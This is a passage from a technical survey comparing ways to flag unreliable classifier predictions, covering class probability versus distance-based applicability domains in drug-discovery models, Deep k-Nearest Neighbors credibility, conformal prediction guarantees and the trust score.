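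The confidence measures differed between classifiers, but each classifier had some form of class probability. In a random forest, each tree sorts the new molecule into a group of training molecules, and the class probability is the share of that group with the predicted label, averaged over the trees. For the forests and neural networks, Klingspohn and colleagues also tried the spread of the ensemble members' outputs, both alone and combined with the class probability.

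Their criterion was AUROC, but with an unusual baseline. They ranked the test molecules from the most reliable predictions of one class, through the doubtful ones, to the most reliable predictions of the other class, and then measured how well the ranking separated the true classes. On the Ames data, the random forest recognises 82.3% of one class and 77.0% of the other. If we draw one molecule from each class, it labels both correctly about 63% of the time, and the pair is then in the right order whatever the measure. It labels both wrongly about 4% of the time, and the order is then wrong whatever the measure. The measure matters only for the remaining third of pairs, in which both molecules get the same label and one of those labels is an error. If the two recognition rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, a random order of the errors scores

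$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2),$$

and the best possible order scores $1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$. FXa, a data set on a blood-clotting enzyme, is so easy that a random order already scores above 95%.

| Random forest predictions ranked by | Ames | FXa |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79.7% | 95.4% |
| Average Euclidean distance to five nearest | 79% | 97% |
| Cosine distance to five nearest | 81% | 97% |
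| Class probability | 87% | 98% |
| Best possible order | 95.9% | 99.8% |

Cosine distance has an AUROC of 81% on the Ames data, which is barely above chance because the baseline here is well above 50%. The rounded figures imply that, in the pairs where the measure matters, class probability ranks the error as the less reliable prediction about 73% of the time, compared with about 54% for cosine distance and about 48% for average Euclidean distance.

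For every classifier, no novelty measure beat a confidence measure in any comparison, and class probability always ranked at or near the top. Klingspohn and colleagues also compared each ranking with random reorderings, a test that a useless measure would pass about one time in twenty.

| Classifier | Class probability | Best novelty measure | Best novelty measure with Tanimoto distance |
|---|---|---|---|
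| Random forest | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Neural networks | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 9 | 6 | 1 |

*Number of data sets, out of ten, on which the measure ranked predictions better than chance.*

Tanimoto distance, the field's usual choice, did worst. Klingspohn and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which novelty measure is best, because most of their rankings were no better than chance.

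On the Ames data, the 30% of molecules with the highest class probabilities had an error rate below 10%, and rejecting the fifth with the lowest removed most of the region where the error rate exceeded 30%. By contrast, the error rate hardly rose with distance under the novelty measures. Neither kind of measure could make up for a poor classifier. The random forest's class probability reached an AUROC of only 59% on the liver data.

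### Why the distances did poorly

Klingspohn and colleagues point out that a remote molecule may lie on either side of the true boundary. If data are scarce near the boundary, the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place and the prediction may be wrong. A molecule can also be remote because it lies at the far edge of its own class, well away from the other class. In the earlier example on a line, the input at 20 is remote, but B is a sensible label for it if everything above 2.5 is a B. A measure that ignores labels flags both kinds of molecule. Klingspohn and colleagues also suggest a second possible cause, which is that distances are hard to estimate in vectors with many entries.

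The results for k-nearest neighbours are some evidence for the explanation about labels. That classifier's class probability is the share of nearby training molecules that carry the predicted label, so it is a measure of training-data support. It was more informative about errors than the average Euclidean distance to the neighbours, scoring 82% against 77% on the Ames data and 80% against 71% on PGP, a set of 186 compounds.

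None of the seven novelty measures was a predicted-class distance, so the benchmark can't show whether adding labels to the distance would have closed the gap. (The trust score, which does compare distances to different classes, also aims at finding errors.)

### Molecules from new chemistry

The benchmark also had few novel molecules for the novelty measures to detect. Klingspohn and colleagues split each data set into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. The split was random for nine of the ten data sets, and the tenth, Ames, used a published split. If a molecule has three close relatives in the data, a random split puts all three in the same part as the molecule less than 1% of the time. Most test molecules with close relatives therefore had at least one in the training set. The results are good evidence for using class probability to find errors among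 familiar kinds of molecule, but little evidence for using it on a chemical series that the model has never seen.

Drug companies regularly work with new series of compounds. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, sorted the records of 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca by date and evaluated classifiers on compounds measured after the training data. Both the fingerprints and the share of successful compounds shifted more over time in project tests, where chemists try one series after another against a single protein, than in general tests of properties such as solubility. On one project test with large shifts, a random forest had an AUROC of 43.7%, worse than guessing, and an ensemble of neural networks reached 61.4%. Ensembles and Bayesian networks, which researchers design partly to indicate uncertainty about unfamiliar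 inputs, made the class probabilities more accurate on the general tests but not on the project tests. The comparison did not include a distance measure, so it shows a weakness of class probability but not that distance would do better.

Distance to the training set helps predict a model's average reliability. Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, trained a neural network on 11 toxicity tasks and kept similar molecules together when they split the data, so that fewer test molecules had close relatives in the training set. They divided the test molecules into quarters by Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training molecule. From the least to the most similar quarter, average AUROC rose from 77% to 86%, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies shrank from 13 percentage points to 8. The class probabilities were therefore less accurate for molecules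 farther from the training set, which is a reason to check distance as well.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. For binding to part of the oestrogen receptor, AUROC rose from 71% in the least similar quarter to 96% in the most similar. On the Ames task, where the distances in the 2017 benchmark did little better than chance, AUROC changed only modestly. Strømme and colleagues warn against treating the trend as a rule for individual molecules.

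Smaller studies differ on how accurate class probabilities remain when the chemistry changes. In *A Decision-Oriented Calibrated Screening Workflow for Tylosin Derivatives*, researchers adjusted a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, then tested a new series of antibiotic derivatives in the laboratory. The probabilities were too optimistic for one bacterium and too cautious for another. But *Machine Learning Exploration of Food-Derived Chemical Space for Potential Nutritional Metabolic Regulators* reports that random-forest probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies on test data split by scaffold, the molecule's core structure.

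Novelty measures may perform poorly partly because of the vectors they are computed from. *Odor-Sight*, a neural network that predicts whether molecules have odorant activity, has a novelty score based on the features of individual atoms. Computed at the network's third layer, the score ranked wrong predictions above right ones with an AUROC of 73.8%. At the last layer, where the network has pooled the atoms' features into a single vector, the AUROC fell to 51%. A threshold on the score sets the model's domain, but the evidence for that threshold is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. The error rate was 9.2% inside the domain and 15% outside, but the outside rate is based on only six errors among 40 compounds, and the inside rate would have produced about four.

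### Using both kinds of measure

Some recent papers define the domain by class probability alone. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* counts a compound as out-of-domain when its predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under this rule, a compound unlike anything in the training set would count as in-domain whenever the classifier was confident about it, so "domain" seems a poor name for what the rule defines.

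The problem is worse if the classifier also chooses the compounds. PROFIS designs candidate drugs for a dopamine receptor by searching for inputs on which a classifier is as confident as possible. This search pushes every candidate towards high confidence, so confidence does little to separate good candidates from bad ones. Rybka and colleagues therefore defined the domain by distance, using the average cosine similarity to the three nearest training molecules. Their neural network's errors grew with distance, but the median prediction was in the wrong class only beyond 0.15. Their support vector machine seemed unusable beyond 0.05, so the right threshold depends on the classifier as well as the data.

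The two kinds of measure partly overlap. *Beyond Heuristics* applied conformal prediction, which can keep more than one label, to 500,000 compounds and 42 toxicity models. A single label remained in 33% of predictions for compounds with a very low score on an index of the applicability domain, and in 65% for compounds with a high score. Predictions for unfamiliar compounds were thus more often ambiguous, but a third of those for the least familiar compounds still looked definite. There were no laboratory results to check whether these were right.

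Combined domains reject a compound if it fails either kind of check. *New QSAR Models to Predict Human Transthyretin Disruption* studies industrial fluorine compounds that interfere with a hormone-carrying protein. It limits a compound's distance to the three nearest training molecules and treats class probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 as uncertain. Jacob and colleagues use three checks, following a framework by Hanser and colleagues. First, a polymer must contain only structural features found in the training set and must have every feature that all the training polymers share. Second, it must be similar enough to its five nearest training polymers. Third, its class probability must not be too close to 50%.

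The similarity check is based on a test of whether class probabilities remain reliable for polymers far from known ones. Jacob and colleagues divided their 48 polyesters by average similarity to the five nearest others, and compared predicted with observed frequencies in each group. The probabilities were unreliable for the 19 polyesters below 0.8 and better for the 29 above it. This is a sensible way to combine the measures, because distance is used to judge whether the class probability is a reliable estimate of the risk of error. However, the groups are very small. The similarity check also ignores labels, so a confident prediction that a polymer won't biodegrade passes all three checks even if its five nearest neighbours all do.

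Jacob and colleagues then made ten new polymers. Seven passed the feature and similarity checks, and the model classified four of them correctly, about what would be expected from random guessing with a 50% chance of being right. The other three failed the feature check despite being very similar to the training polymers. The model got all three wrong, which would happen one time in eight with random guessing.

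## Deep k-nearest neighbors: counting the labels of neighbours at every layer

In the drug-discovery benchmark, counting the labels of nearby molecules predicted errors better than measuring the distance to those molecules. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) applied a similar count to deep networks in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. Their method, DkNN, finds the training examples nearest to an input at every layer of a trained network and counts how many carry each label. It does not retrain the network.

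### From neighbours to credibility

A program first runs the whole training set through the network and stores each layer's features, together with the labels. For a new input, it computes the features at every layer and finds the k training examples whose features at that layer are most similar. Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so a hashing technique first narrows the search to a short list of likely neighbours.

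A network with $L$ layers gives $L \times k$ neighbours, and the same training example may appear at several layers. For each candidate label $j$, the program counts the neighbours that have any other label. This count is the input's nonconformity with that label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{L} \big|\{\, i \in N_\lambda(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\big|,$$

where $N_\lambda(x)$ contains the $k$ neighbours at layer $\lambda$.

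A count is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal, since ordinary images may also have neighbours from several classes in the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel therefore hold out a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on, and compute each one's nonconformity with its true label. (Training examples would not do, because each would find itself among its own neighbours.) The empirical p-value of label $j$ is the share of the $n$ calibration examples whose count was at least as high:

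$$p_j(x) = \frac{\big|\{\text{calibration examples with } \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}\big|}{n}.$$

DkNN predicts the label with the highest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel call that p-value the prediction's credibility. They define confidence as one minus the second-highest p-value. We call this conformal confidence to distinguish it from softmax confidence.

Suppose a network has three layers and DkNN uses four neighbours at each, so counts run from 0 to 12. Of 20 calibration examples, nine have a count of 0, five have 1, three have 2, and the other three have 3, 5 and 8. DkNN labels each of the following inputs "cat".

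| Neighbours at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Nonconformity with "cat" | Credibility | Conformal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cats, 1 dog | 4 cats | 4 cats | 1 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 cat, 2 dogs, 1 horse | 2 cats, 2 horses | 4 cats | 5 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 cats, 2 dogs | 2 cats, 2 dogs | 3 cats, 1 dog | 5 | 10% | 95% |

The input in the middle row has only cats nearby at the last layer, so the network itself may well be confident, but its neighbours at earlier layers come from three classes. The input in the bottom row lies between cats and dogs at every layer. Both have a credibility of 10%, because credibility depends only on the total count. Low credibility can therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar or ambiguous. Conformal confidence does little to distinguish the two cases. It was high for a large majority of inputs in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, so they focused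 on credibility.

### What calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee if the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when they all come independently from the same source. The new input's nonconformity with its true label is then equally likely to have any rank in the group. With 750 calibration examples, the number Papernot and McDaniel used for digits, the true label has at most a 38/751 chance (about 5.1%) of getting a p-value of 5% or less. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so it is never below the true label's. A system that rejects every prediction with a credibility of 5% or less will therefore reject at most about 5.1% of ordinary inputs.

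This limits how many false alarms the system raises, but not how many errors or OOD inputs it misses. The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, even a random number. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) keeps the conformal procedure but changes the score for language models that answer questions. Its score combines how often an answer recurs across samples with evidence from the model's layers. The guarantee still holds, and a better score only makes the resulting sets of candidate answers more useful.

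*Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025) notes that the guarantee is also an average over training data and future inputs, so the rate for one particular calibration set may be somewhat higher. The guarantee averages over classes too, so a traffic-sign classifier could keep to the 5% limit while rejecting every example of a sign that makes up 2% of the data. One remedy is to compare a candidate label only with calibration examples of that class. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes CONFINE, a method by Huang and colleagues that includes this option. Comparing within a class takes a lot of calibration data. Papernot and McDaniel had 850 calibration images for 43 kinds of traffic sign, about 20 per class, so p-values computed within a class would move in steps of about five percentage points.

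The guarantee does not hold for OOD inputs. A letter shown to a digit classifier does not come from the same source as the calibration digits, so its nonconformity can fall anywhere among theirs. It also has no true label among the ten classes, so the guarantee applies to none of its p-values. A rotated digit still has a true label, but it is not exchangeable with upright ones. Low credibility is still evidence that an input is unusual, because few ordinary inputs have it. High credibility is much weaker evidence that an input is ordinary, because the theory does not rule out OOD inputs whose neighbours agree.

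### Results on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN, and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Their networks were small, with four layers for the digits and five for the signs. They used 75 neighbours per layer, so each prediction depended on 300 or 375 neighbours.

| Data set | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of DkNN |
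|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Replacing the network's answer with DkNN's thus made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary test images. The network's softmax confidence was almost always above 80%, but DkNN's credibility scores varied more, especially on SVHN, which has more images that are hard to classify.

Papernot and McDaniel judge credibility partly by whether it matches accuracy, so that predictions with 70% credibility would be right about 70% of the time. But credibility is a p-value, which doesn't measure the probability that a prediction is correct. Because of the calibration, roughly a tenth of ordinary digits should get a p-value below 10% for their true label. DkNN misclassifies only 0.9% of MNIST digits, so at least about nine in ten of its predictions with credibility below 10% should be correct. Low credibility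 on an ordinary digit is therefore a poor reason to think the prediction is wrong.

To find labelling errors, the researchers searched for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. Some of the images they found in MNIST and SVHN had plainly wrong labels, and others were ambiguous, such as house numbers with part of a neighbouring digit visible. They found no mislabelled traffic signs.

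For unfamiliar inputs, they used NotMNIST (letters in computer fonts), CIFAR-10 photographs, and the ordinary test images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

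(The paper's introduction puts DkNN's credibility on such inputs below 10%, which is true only of the MNIST network.)

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two columns use different scales. A credibility of 6% means that only 6% of the calibration examples had as many neighbours with other labels, so about 94% of ordinary inputs had better support. We can estimate the AUROC by subtracting the mean credibility from 100%, which gives about 94% for the letters, 91% for the rotated digits, 85% for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 82% for the rotated house numbers. These estimates are cautious, because DkNN's chosen label has at least as much support as the true one. We cannot convert the softmax averages this way, since we don't know from an average confidence of 52% how many ordinary images score lower. The table therefore shows that DkNN separated the unfamiliar images fairly well, but not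 how much it improved on softmax confidence.

### What the counts leave out

DkNN uses distance to find the neighbours and then keeps only their labels, as Hellman's rejection rule does. In the earlier example on a line (A at 0 and 1, B at 4 and 5), treat the position as the only layer and use two neighbours. The input at 20 then has a nonconformity of zero with B. No calibration example can have a lower count, so the credibility is 100%, although the input is 15 units from any training point. An input at 2,000 would also get 100%. (Scores that keep the distance itself do not have this blind spot.)

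Cosine similarity discards still more, because it ignores the length of a feature vector. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, the features at each layer generally settle into a fixed direction as the input moves outward along a ray. The input's neighbours and credibility then stop changing. If the neighbours all have the same label, the credibility stays at 100% however far the input goes.

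Credibility also leaves out the network's own prediction because, as with the distances, it takes the best value over all classes. The label with the highest p-value is the one that most neighbours carry, so DkNN's prediction is in effect a vote among the neighbours from all the layers, and credibility measures the support for that label. At 3.5 the original classifier predicts A, but both neighbours are from B, so DkNN returns B with a credibility of 100%. That corrects the classifier, but anyone who kept the classifier's answer and used credibility as a warning would get no warning. They would need the p-value of A, which has the highest possible nonconformity.

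Counting labels can give full credibility to an input far from all the data, so distance alone does not explain why DkNN flagged letters and photographs. The likely reason is that their neighbours' labels differed between layers. A letter might have 4s, 7s and 9s nearby in an early layer, where the features describe strokes, but only 4s near the output. If ordinary digits rarely have such mixed neighbours, the letter has more neighbours with labels other than the predicted one than they do, and its credibility is low. This cannot happen in the example of the input on the line, which has only one layer.

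This explanation is an inference, because Papernot and McDaniel show the neighbours' labels layer by layer only for ordinary images and for images altered to mislead the network. In the lower layers, the neighbours of altered traffic signs had a wider variety of labels than those of ordinary signs, and for both kinds of image the number of different labels fell towards the output. Unfamiliar images may follow the same pattern, but mixed labels within every layer would also produce low credibility. In either case, DkNN detects unfamiliar inputs only if their neighbours' labels vary more than usual. An attacker can also give an altered input false support by bringing its features close to those of training examples of the wrong class.

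The network's training also affects the neighbours. Papernot and Frosst report that training the hidden layers to mix the classes improved DkNN's neighbour search more than training them to keep the classes apart. They suggest that the mixed layers learn features common to all classes, and that unfamiliar inputs then land farther from the training data. But greater distance alone cannot lower credibility, so any benefit to DkNN would have to come from more varied labels among the neighbours. They also suggest that mixing makes the clusters of different classes overlap more in ambiguous regions, which would make the neighbours' labels more varied.

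### Later tests

In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared the AUROC of DkNN and softmax confidence. They tested 31 pairings of five training sets with various kinds of unfamiliar image, including mirrored and upside-down versions of the ordinary test images. DkNN had the higher AUROC in 23 pairings and the lower in seven, with one tie. Its AUROC was higher in all 12 pairings for the networks trained on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but lower in four of the seven for the CIFAR-10 network.

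The researchers also measured the training-set distance in each of these layers and took the average. The table gives six of the pairings, with distances from networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | DkNN | Training-set distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 88.2% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 69.7% | 85.4% | 96.9% |
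| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 87.3% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 61.5% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 72.5% | 63.5% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 35.6% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

For the SVHN network and CIFAR-10 photographs, DkNN's 87.3% is close to the 85% we estimated from Papernot and McDaniel's average credibility. Softmax confidence is about five points lower, a much smaller gap than we might expect from their averages of 15% for credibility and 52% for softmax confidence. The networks differ, so this is only a rough check.

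Counting labels fails on CIFAR-10. Handwritten characters look nothing like colour photographs, and distance separates them almost perfectly, but DkNN's AUROC is only 58.7%. Softmax confidence also does worst on CIFAR-10, and all the methods are weak on CIFAR-100. Bahri and colleagues trained a small network for ten epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary photographs may well have had neighbours with mixed labels in that network too, in which case mixed labels would not have made an unfamiliar image stand out.

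Bahri and colleagues conjecture that distance carries more information about unfamiliar inputs than the neighbours' labels do, but their evidence is mixed. Their preferred method, which trains the network on softened labels before measuring distance, beat DkNN on 20 of the 31 pairings. With ordinary training, distance did better on 17 pairings and DkNN on 14. Distance did better on all ten pairings for networks trained on greyscale images, but on only seven of the 21 for networks trained on colour images. On the house numbers in the table, distance did worse than chance because its scores marked them as more familiar than ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

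The labels can also yield more than DkNN's total. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, keep the full list of label counts at each layer. They first estimate the usual share $\pi_i$ of neighbours from each class $i$ among ordinary inputs for which the network makes the same prediction. If an input has $k_i$ neighbours from class $i$, its score at that layer is

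$$T = \sum_i k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

Suppose that inputs the network labels A usually have 60% A neighbours and 40% B neighbours at an early layer. With ten neighbours, an input with six As and four Bs scores 0, and one with two As and eight Bs scores 3.3. An input with ten As scores 5.1 because complete agreement is unusual where ordinary inputs have mixed neighbours, although DkNN would count it as perfectly supported at that layer. Unlike DkNN's credibility, the score also depends on the network's prediction.

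Raghuram and colleagues turn each layer's score into a p-value and combine the p-values. Their method beat DkNN in every OOD comparison. These comparisons used NotMNIST letters for an MNIST network, and house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better, but it was trained on examples of outliers. The label counts still don't include the distances to the neighbours. In the example on the line, if inputs labelled B normally have only B neighbours, the input at 20 scores 0 and looks entirely normal.

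The size of network activations has become a further difficulty. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, point out that activations in modern networks easily exceed a million dimensions. Storing one such layer for a million training images would take a trillion numbers. Their method, MACS, compresses each layer's activations, groups them into clusters and uses the clusters to estimate how likely each class is. It then compares these estimates across the layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class. They report that MACS finds both errors and OOD inputs better on two large image networks than the existing methods they tested, which did not include DkNN. MACS scales an input's cluster memberships to add up to one, so it loses some information about distance, as other scores with a fixed sum do.

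Some recent conformal methods still rely on neighbours' labels alone. One part of *DANCE* (2026) goes through an input's neighbours from nearest to farthest, using a calibration set to decide how many to include, and returns every label found among them. The theorem guarantees how often the true label will be among those returned, again on average and for exchangeable data. On the line, B comes first and A third for the inputs at 3.5 and 20, so the method returns the same labels for both.

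CONFINE puts the distances back into the nonconformity score. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* defines the score for a candidate label, at one chosen layer, as the average distance to the nearest examples with that label divided by the average distance to the nearest examples with any other label. With one neighbour of each kind and ordinary distance on the line, label A scores 0.06 for the input at 0.8, and label B scores 0.79 for the input at 20. The score approaches 1 as the input moves farther out, because the gap between the classes becomes small compared with the distance to either. If most calibration examples have low scores, as they would when they lie close to their own class, the input at 20 gets low credibility even though its nearest neighbours all have the same label.

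## The trust score: comparing the predicted class with its nearest rival

The trust score is the other-class distance divided by the predicted-class distance. It is high when the predicted class is much closer to the input than any other class, and below 1 when some other class is closer. Jiang and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as an alternative to the classifier's own confidence. It needs only the labelled training data and the classifier's predictions, so it works with any kind of classifier. CONFINE's nonconformity score is the inverse ratio, which researchers had used in conformal prediction with nearest neighbours well before 2018. Surprise adequacy, a measure from software testing, is a ratio with a different denominator.

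### The two algorithms

One mislabelled training point can distort a nearest-neighbour distance, so Jiang and colleagues first remove the sparsest points of each class. Their Algorithm 1 takes the $n$ training points of one class and finds, for each point, the radius $r_k$ of the smallest ball around it that contains $k$ of them, counting the point itself. A large radius means that the point has few others of its class nearby. The algorithm then finds the smallest cutoff $\varepsilon$ that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the points exceed, and keeps the rest:

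$$\hat H = \{\, x_i : r_k(x_i) \leq \varepsilon \,\}.$$

This step does not involve the classifier, so a program can run it once and store the result.

Algorithm 2 scores a new input. If $\hat H_c$ is what remains of class $c$, the trust score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y(x)} d(x, \hat H_c)}{d(x, \hat H_{\hat y(x)})}.$$

The table gives the scores for the earlier example on a line (A at 0 and 1, B at 4 and 5) without any filtering.

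| Input | Predicted class | Other-class distance | Predicted-class distance | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 3.2 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 3.5 | A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | B | 19 | 15 | 1.27 |

Without filtering, the mislabelled A point at 3.6 from the earlier example raises the trust score of the input at 3.5 from 0.2 to 5. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1/3$, Algorithm 1 drops this point because its radius is 2.6, while the A points at 0 and 1 each have a radius of 1. The score then returns to 0.2.

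The filter cannot distinguish a mislabelled point from a rare but genuine one. If a class includes an unusual variety with fewer than $k$ examples, the filter may remove all of them, and correct predictions for that variety will then receive lower trust scores. Jiang and colleagues' published code also offers a filter that removes points whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, but they did not test it in the paper.

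### Far from all the data

The trust score has no units. If we multiply every distance by ten, the score stays the same, so a score of 2 always means the nearest rival class is twice as far away as the predicted class. This makes scores easy to read, but the score doesn't show whether either class is close.

Let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the training set, the largest distance between any two training points. We can get from the input to any point of another class by going first to the nearest point of the predicted class and then on from there, and the second leg is at most $\Delta$. The other-class distance therefore exceeds the predicted-class distance by at most $\Delta$. The same argument with the classes swapped gives the opposite bound, so

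$$|D_{\text{other}}(x) - D_{\text{same}}(x)| \leq \Delta, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad |\xi(x) - 1| \leq \frac{\Delta}{D_{\text{same}}(x)}.$$

On the line, $\Delta$ is 5, so the score at 20 must lie within 5/15, or 0.33, of 1. At 2,000 the score is 1.002. An input's trust score therefore tends to 1, like CONFINE's score, as the input moves away from all the training data. An input at 2.5, midway between the classes, also scores 1.

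Inputs only moderately far from the data can be more of a problem for the trust score. In the earlier comparison of tasks, the classifier was right about the inputs at 0.8, 2 and 4.3, which have trust scores of 16, 2 and 11, and wrong about the one at 3.5, which has a score of 0.2. The AUROC for error detection is therefore 100%. The OOD input at 6.5, which the classifier labels B, scores 3.7. That is higher than the scores of the inputs at 2 and 3.5, so the AUROC for OOD detection is only 50%, compared with 100% for the training-set distance and 75% for the predicted-class distance on the same five inputs.

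A limit of 1 can still be low enough to serve as a warning. In *MACEst*, Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021) trained a random forest on MNIST digits and gave it 10,000 images of random noise. The forest's confidence was above 80% on about 30% of the noise images, even after recalibration. For the trust score, they measured distances between images after reducing each one to 50 numbers. On the noise, 95% of the trust scores were 1.05 or lower, whereas test digits scored around 2, so a threshold a little above 1 would have rejected nearly all the noise. This works only if ordinary inputs score well above 1 and the OOD inputs are very far away.

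### What the theorem guarantees

The Bayes-optimal classifier $h^*$ always picks the class with the highest true probability. Jiang and colleagues proved that a high trust score indicates that the classifier agrees with $h^*$, and a low score indicates that it disagrees.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the data:

- The inputs of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A fraction $\eta$, smaller than $\alpha$, may be noise scattered around the surface.
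- On the surface, the density of each class is continuous and never falls to zero. Near the edge of the class's high-density region $M_c$ the density changes neither too gradually nor too abruptly, and the region is nowhere arbitrarily thin.
- Every class has a positive probability.
- There is a margin $\gamma$ such that, for any input $x$ and any two classes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(i \mid x) > P(j \mid x).$$

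In words, a class that is clearly closer is also more probable. Write $s$ for the input's distance to the true high-density region of the predicted class and $o$ for its distance to that of the nearest rival. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the largest error in estimating any class's region from $n$ training points. If $n$ is large enough, then with high probability, for all inputs and all classifiers at once,

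$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{s + \epsilon_n}\Big(\frac{o}{s} + 1\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x) \neq h^*(x),$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{o + \epsilon_n}\Big(\frac{s}{o} + 1\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x) = h^*(x).$$

The terms with $\epsilon_n$ shrink to zero as the training set grows. In that limit, if $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means the classifier disagrees with the ideal one, and a score above 1.25 means it agrees. The theorem does not cover scores in between.

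The proof is short once we have a bound on $\epsilon_n$. Each measured distance is wrong by at most $\epsilon_n$, so the trust score is at least $(o - \epsilon_n)/(s + \epsilon_n)$. This equals $o/s$ minus the correction term in the first line. So if the trust score is below the threshold, $o/s$ is below $1 - \gamma$. By the margin assumption, the rival is then more probable than the predicted class, so the ideal classifier would not have chosen the predicted class. The second line follows in the same way. Much of the result comes from the margin assumption, under which distance already reveals the more probable class. The theorem adds that a finite sample is enough to measure the distances.

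How large a sample depends on the dimension $d$ of the surface, not on the number of measurements per input. One term in the bound on $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $n^{-1/(2d)}$. Halving that term takes 16 times as much data if $d$ is 2, and about a trillion times as much if $d$ is 20. (This is an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster.)

A prediction can agree with the ideal classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of the inputs at some point belong to class A and 40% to class B, the ideal classifier predicts A and is wrong 40% of the time, and any classifier that agrees with it makes the same errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that the theorem identifies predictions that are unreasonable given the data, but is not guaranteed to predict misclassification. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) adds that agreement with the ideal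 classifier helps to identify correct predictions if the ideal classifier rarely errs. That paper uses the trust score as a stand-in for how far down the classifier's ranking the true class lies, which is unknown at test time.

The theorem is no help with inputs from unknown classes either, since even the ideal classifier has no right answer to give.

### Experiments on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on each data set. They then measured how many predictions were right among those with scores above a given percentile, and how many were wrong among those with the lowest scores. This test depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so they did not compare the score with recalibrated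 confidence.

The trust score did better than confidence across the data sets and classifiers. It had an advantage in that Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation on the training set to choose the $\alpha$ that was best at finding errors, while confidence had no setting to tune.

The trust score also beat a ratio that ignores the prediction, the distance to the closest class divided by the distance to the second closest. For the input at 3.5, this ratio is 0.2 and the case looks clear-cut, whether the classifier answers A or B. Without filtering, the trust score is the inverse of this ratio whenever the classifier picks the closest class, so the two rank inputs differently only because of predictions that disagree with the nearest neighbour. The comparison is therefore direct evidence that the predicted label helps find errors, though the filter may account for part of the gain.

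The trust score's advantage over confidence shrank as classifiers improved. As Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for longer on small images of digits, the trust score stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin.

The trust score brought little or no gain on larger image sets. The networks had accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST, 95.5% on SVHN, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues measured distances between logits, between the features of the layer before them, and between those features after compression to 20 dimensions, but the choice made little difference. They skipped the filter because choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation did not help. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so it does not strictly cover these runs. They call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result".

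High accuracy cannot explain that last failure, because the CIFAR-100 network misclassified almost three in ten images. A possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the nearest image of the right class is likely to be farther away. Any of the 99 other classes might also happen to have a closer image.

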